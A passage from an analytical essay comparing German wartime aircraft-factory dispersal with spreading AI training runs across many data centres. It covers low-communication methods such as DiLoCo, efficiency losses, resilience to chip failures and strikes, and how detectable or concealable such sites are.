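The other remedy is to exchange less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. It then reports how far its parameters have moved. For M sites, the average movement is

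Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where θ_start is the set of parameters they all began with and θ_m is the set that site m has reached. A second calculation uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the result.

Exchanging every 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold. In the example, the chips would compute for 500 seconds and then wait for 16, so they would be waiting only 3 per cent of the time. Later versions of DiLoCo divide the model into fragments and send them in turn while the computing continues. Sending the 16 terabits over the whole 500 seconds would then require a link of only 32 gigabits a second.

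German aircraft firms checked their master jigs against a single control jig. The models at sites that use DiLoCo also drift apart between checks, but the sites correct the drift over a cable in seconds or minutes, and each gets an exact copy of the corrected model.

### How much efficiency is lost

In the original DiLoCo experiments, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small test of this effect using perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. With two workers, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged at every step, 35.4 at every 128 steps and 36.4 at every 512. With four workers, the result at 128 steps was slightly better than ordinary training, so differences of a few per cent in such a small test may be partly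 chance.

Training also becomes less efficient as it is spread over more sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to dividing the computing by 1.5, so eight sites did the work of about five. If each further eightfold increase brought the same proportional loss, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a run at one site. A run over 300 sites, roughly the number that the German aircraft industry reached, would need three times as much. Frydag, by comparison, thought that dispersal had required 20 per cent more workers.

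More recent results look better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), a Google team split training among eight independent groups of chips and compared the results with ordinary training. A model with 5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for the ordinary version. The team found no clear difference between the two methods in models of up to 9 billion parameters, though split training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

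The tests might not detect a moderate loss, because the ordinary version's own score varied between 69.7 and 70.1 under different simulated conditions. The team reports that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which suggests that the rule of 1.5 for each eightfold increase may be too pessimistic for the largest models.

But nobody has published a test near the largest scale. By a common rule, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Google's 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10²² operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 17,000 times as many.

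Volunteers and small companies have gone a little further by pooling computers over the internet. By the end of 2025, their largest training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing that Grok 4 did. In one of these, INTELLECT-1, the computers worked separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs of this kind are technically feasible, but that their organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A government would not have to rely on volunteers, so gathering chips would be much less of an obstacle.

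### Losing part of a training run

Google's team designed its method mainly to cope with chip failures. In ordinary training, one failure can stop every chip. In the new method, only the group with the failed chip stops, and a central synchroniser keeps combining results from the others. When the stopped group returns, it copies the current model from another group and rejoins.

The team simulated very large clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. At 1.2 million chips, a chip would fail about every 26 seconds. The table gives the share of each cluster's time that went into useful work.

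| Independent groups | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The same design should help a project survive an attack. If a bomb destroyed one of eight equal sites, the other seven could continue at seven-eighths of the original speed. The simulation did not test this. It covered only scattered, temporary failures, whereas a bomb would remove a whole site for months or permanently.

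The synchroniser could be a weak point, since every group sends its results there, much as Focke-Wulf's eastern plants all got their jigs from Gassen. But the synchroniser would be far easier to replace than Gassen, because it runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips and operators could restart it elsewhere from a saved copy.

### What companies do across campuses

Companies already train models on more than one site. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses. In May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network of large AI data centres to train models across different regions. Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy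 nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. That is over 20 times Epoch's estimate for its 23-site network, though Microsoft's cables may also carry other traffic.

Companies that spread AI computing over several sites do so to get more electricity, not to survive an attack. Many utilities cannot or will not supply several gigawatts to one place. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid have taken over 55 months to process. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to operate, and to split a training run over several sites mainly when it needs more than about 10 gigawatts.

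Some of the work is also easier to split than the calculations above suggest. Developers now use much of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Separate sites can generate the attempts using a version of the model that is a few training steps out of date. More than 800 computers across the internet contributed to one such run, INTELLECT-2, in which generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. This resembles how Messerschmitt could assemble aircraft in forest sheds while the engines came from elsewhere.

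### Comparing the costs with Germany's

The railways were the biggest weakness of Germany's scattered factories. AI sites would depend on optical fibre instead, and thousands of kilometres of cable are hard to guard. In a ring like Epoch's, one cut would slow communication between the sites, and two would divide the network. Sites that use DiLoCo could at first keep training alone. In the original tests, there was little loss of quality with 500 steps between synchronisations, which would take about 42 minutes at 5 seconds a step. German industry had stocks of parts and kept going for months after the railways began to fail.

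A long break in the cable would still do less harm than a broken railway, because the sites could save their work and resume after the repair. A courier could carry the trillion-parameter model on a single drive, as couriers for the Fighter Staff carried scarce parts. That would preserve the model but be far too slow for normal training.

Germany's scattered plants ran short of experienced managers. AI developers can run the software at every site from one office and send a design change to all of them at once, without altering any jigs. But technicians have to be on site to replace failed chips, pumps and cables. Epoch AI lists the local supply of skilled workers, separate permits and more complicated scheduling among the drawbacks of using many sites. It does not estimate how many more people a dispersed project would need, so it offers no figure to compare with Frydag's 20 per cent.

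Dispersed German plants also tied up material because each had to hold its own stock. Software avoids this problem because extra copies of a model cost almost nothing, but each site would still need its own spare electrical transformers, pumps and chips.

The most important difference is probably that AI computing lacks spare capacity. German aircraft factories could add a second shift when bombs destroyed part of their plant, but owners of expensive AI chips already try to keep them busy day and night. After the first strike in the UAE, AWS warned that rising demand in the two undamaged zones could delay customers who wanted new machines. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is, although he has an interest in Amazon building more of it.

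A project without idle chips would have to buy spare capacity to avoid slowing down when it lost a site. With N equal sites, it would need 1/(N − 1) more capacity than the work requires, which is 50 per cent for three sites, 14 per cent for eight and 4.5 per cent for 23. Epoch put the cost of its 10-gigawatt design at about $90 billion for construction and $150 billion for the racks, so a 4.5 per cent reserve would cost about $11 billion. Spreading the work over more sites therefore lowers the cost of protecting against the loss of one, but the project would still slow down if it lost several.

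A government could also take chips from other users, as German officials did with ball bearings after Schweinfurt. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest AI data centre held less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a country with many data centres might find replacements quickly. The chips would not all have to match. Douillard and colleagues trained models on a mix of two chip generations, with the slowest chips 18 per cent behind the fastest, and model quality was about the same as when every group waited for the slowest. The loss would fall on the commercial services that had been using the chips.

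The Survey attributed the lost production of about 9,000 German aircraft to dispersal. Much of that loss probably came from dismantling factories in the middle of production, so the figure is a poor guide to what an AI project would lose. A developer that builds on scattered sites from the start loses no output to a move, just as Sweden lost none by building new workshops in rock.

Remote sites are also less of a handicap for AI computing than they were for factories. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that AI models take far longer to process a request than the data takes to cross the globe. Chinese planners had to choose between steep valleys and good transport for their factories, but a data centre in a remote valley would mainly need power, cooling and a data cable.

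Dispersal protects each site less than it did in 1944, when bombers could seldom hit a small, isolated building. In 2026, drones hit individual data centres. A state that scatters its computing today must either have more sites than its enemy can attack or keep some of them secret. It must also divide its air defences among all the sites.

### Finding the sites

Large AI data centres are easier to measure than German aircraft factories were. In the first half of 1944, Germany produced 2.4 times as many single-engine fighters as the Allies estimated. Epoch AI, which uses satellite images and permits to estimate data centres' power, expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. In September 2026, its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. The database includes sites in China. Epoch estimated in November that Huawei's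 data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

This comparison is biased in favour of present-day analysts. The Survey could check Allied estimates against German records, whereas the factor of 1.4 is Epoch's own judgement of its accuracy. Most owners of AI data centres also do not hide them, and many announce their plans. The missing 56 per cent is not a measure of secret computing, because much of it may be in places that Epoch has not yet studied.

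A government hiding a data centre could keep the permits secret, but it would still have to remove the heat. Cooling towers are visible from above, though a river or the sea could carry the heat away less conspicuously. The site would also need power lines and substations, or its own power station.

Chips also leave a trail in sales records. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt can power about 370,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and a supplier would find it hard to leave a sale that large out of its accounts. Horinger, however, uses Huawei's Ascend chips. A country that makes its own chips can keep the sales records at home, though foreign intelligence services could still try to estimate how many its factories produce.

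The best way to avoid detection may be to use sites that look like ordinary data centres. Vogt and Kollars count more than 10,000 data centres worldwide and say a traditional one outside the big cloud companies typically needs about 20 MW of power. A state could in principle divide a gigawatt among 50 of these. It would have to rebuild them first, because AI racks can need more than 100 kW each, while ordinary racks need only 5 to 15 kW. Many of the buildings may be unsuitable.

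Using so many small sites could also waste a lot of computing. If efficiency falls by a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, 50 sites would need about 2.1 times the computing of a single campus. Adding sites to make up for this would reduce efficiency further. To train a model as fast as a one-gigawatt campus, the state would need about 130 sites, 2.6 gigawatts and nearly a million chips. The buildings might go unnoticed, but the state would have to order 2.6 times as many chips as it would for the campus. If Google's newer methods work as well at this scale as they did in its tests, hiding would take much less extra computing.

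A state could avoid most of this waste by joining its sites with very fast fibre, as in Epoch's design, but such a network would be easier to find. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would use 300 MW, and the network would need thousands of kilometres of new cable. Epoch AI considers computing in large data centres on a dedicated network easy to track. Transformer reports a worry that decentralised training could make it much harder for governments to know who has enough computing to train the most advanced models. That worry is better founded for many small sites on ordinary connections, but there is less evidence that this arrangement works at full scale than there is for any other.

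Concealment also affects what an enemy learns after an attack. The Allies judged bomb damage largely by missing roofs, which helped many German factories avoid a second raid. In March 2026, Amazon's public log showed which zones had lost power and which services were failing, and that the remaining zones were short of capacity. Customers needed this information to rescue their data. On 3 March, Amazon began sending most updates privately to the customers affected.

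A secret AI project would not publish such a log, so an attacker would have to judge the damage from outside. Satellite images of Amazon's Bahrain site showed extensive damage, according to Egypt Independent, but a damaged building may still contain working chips. The cooling equipment would probably be a better guide than the roof, because chips training a model must continuously shed heat.
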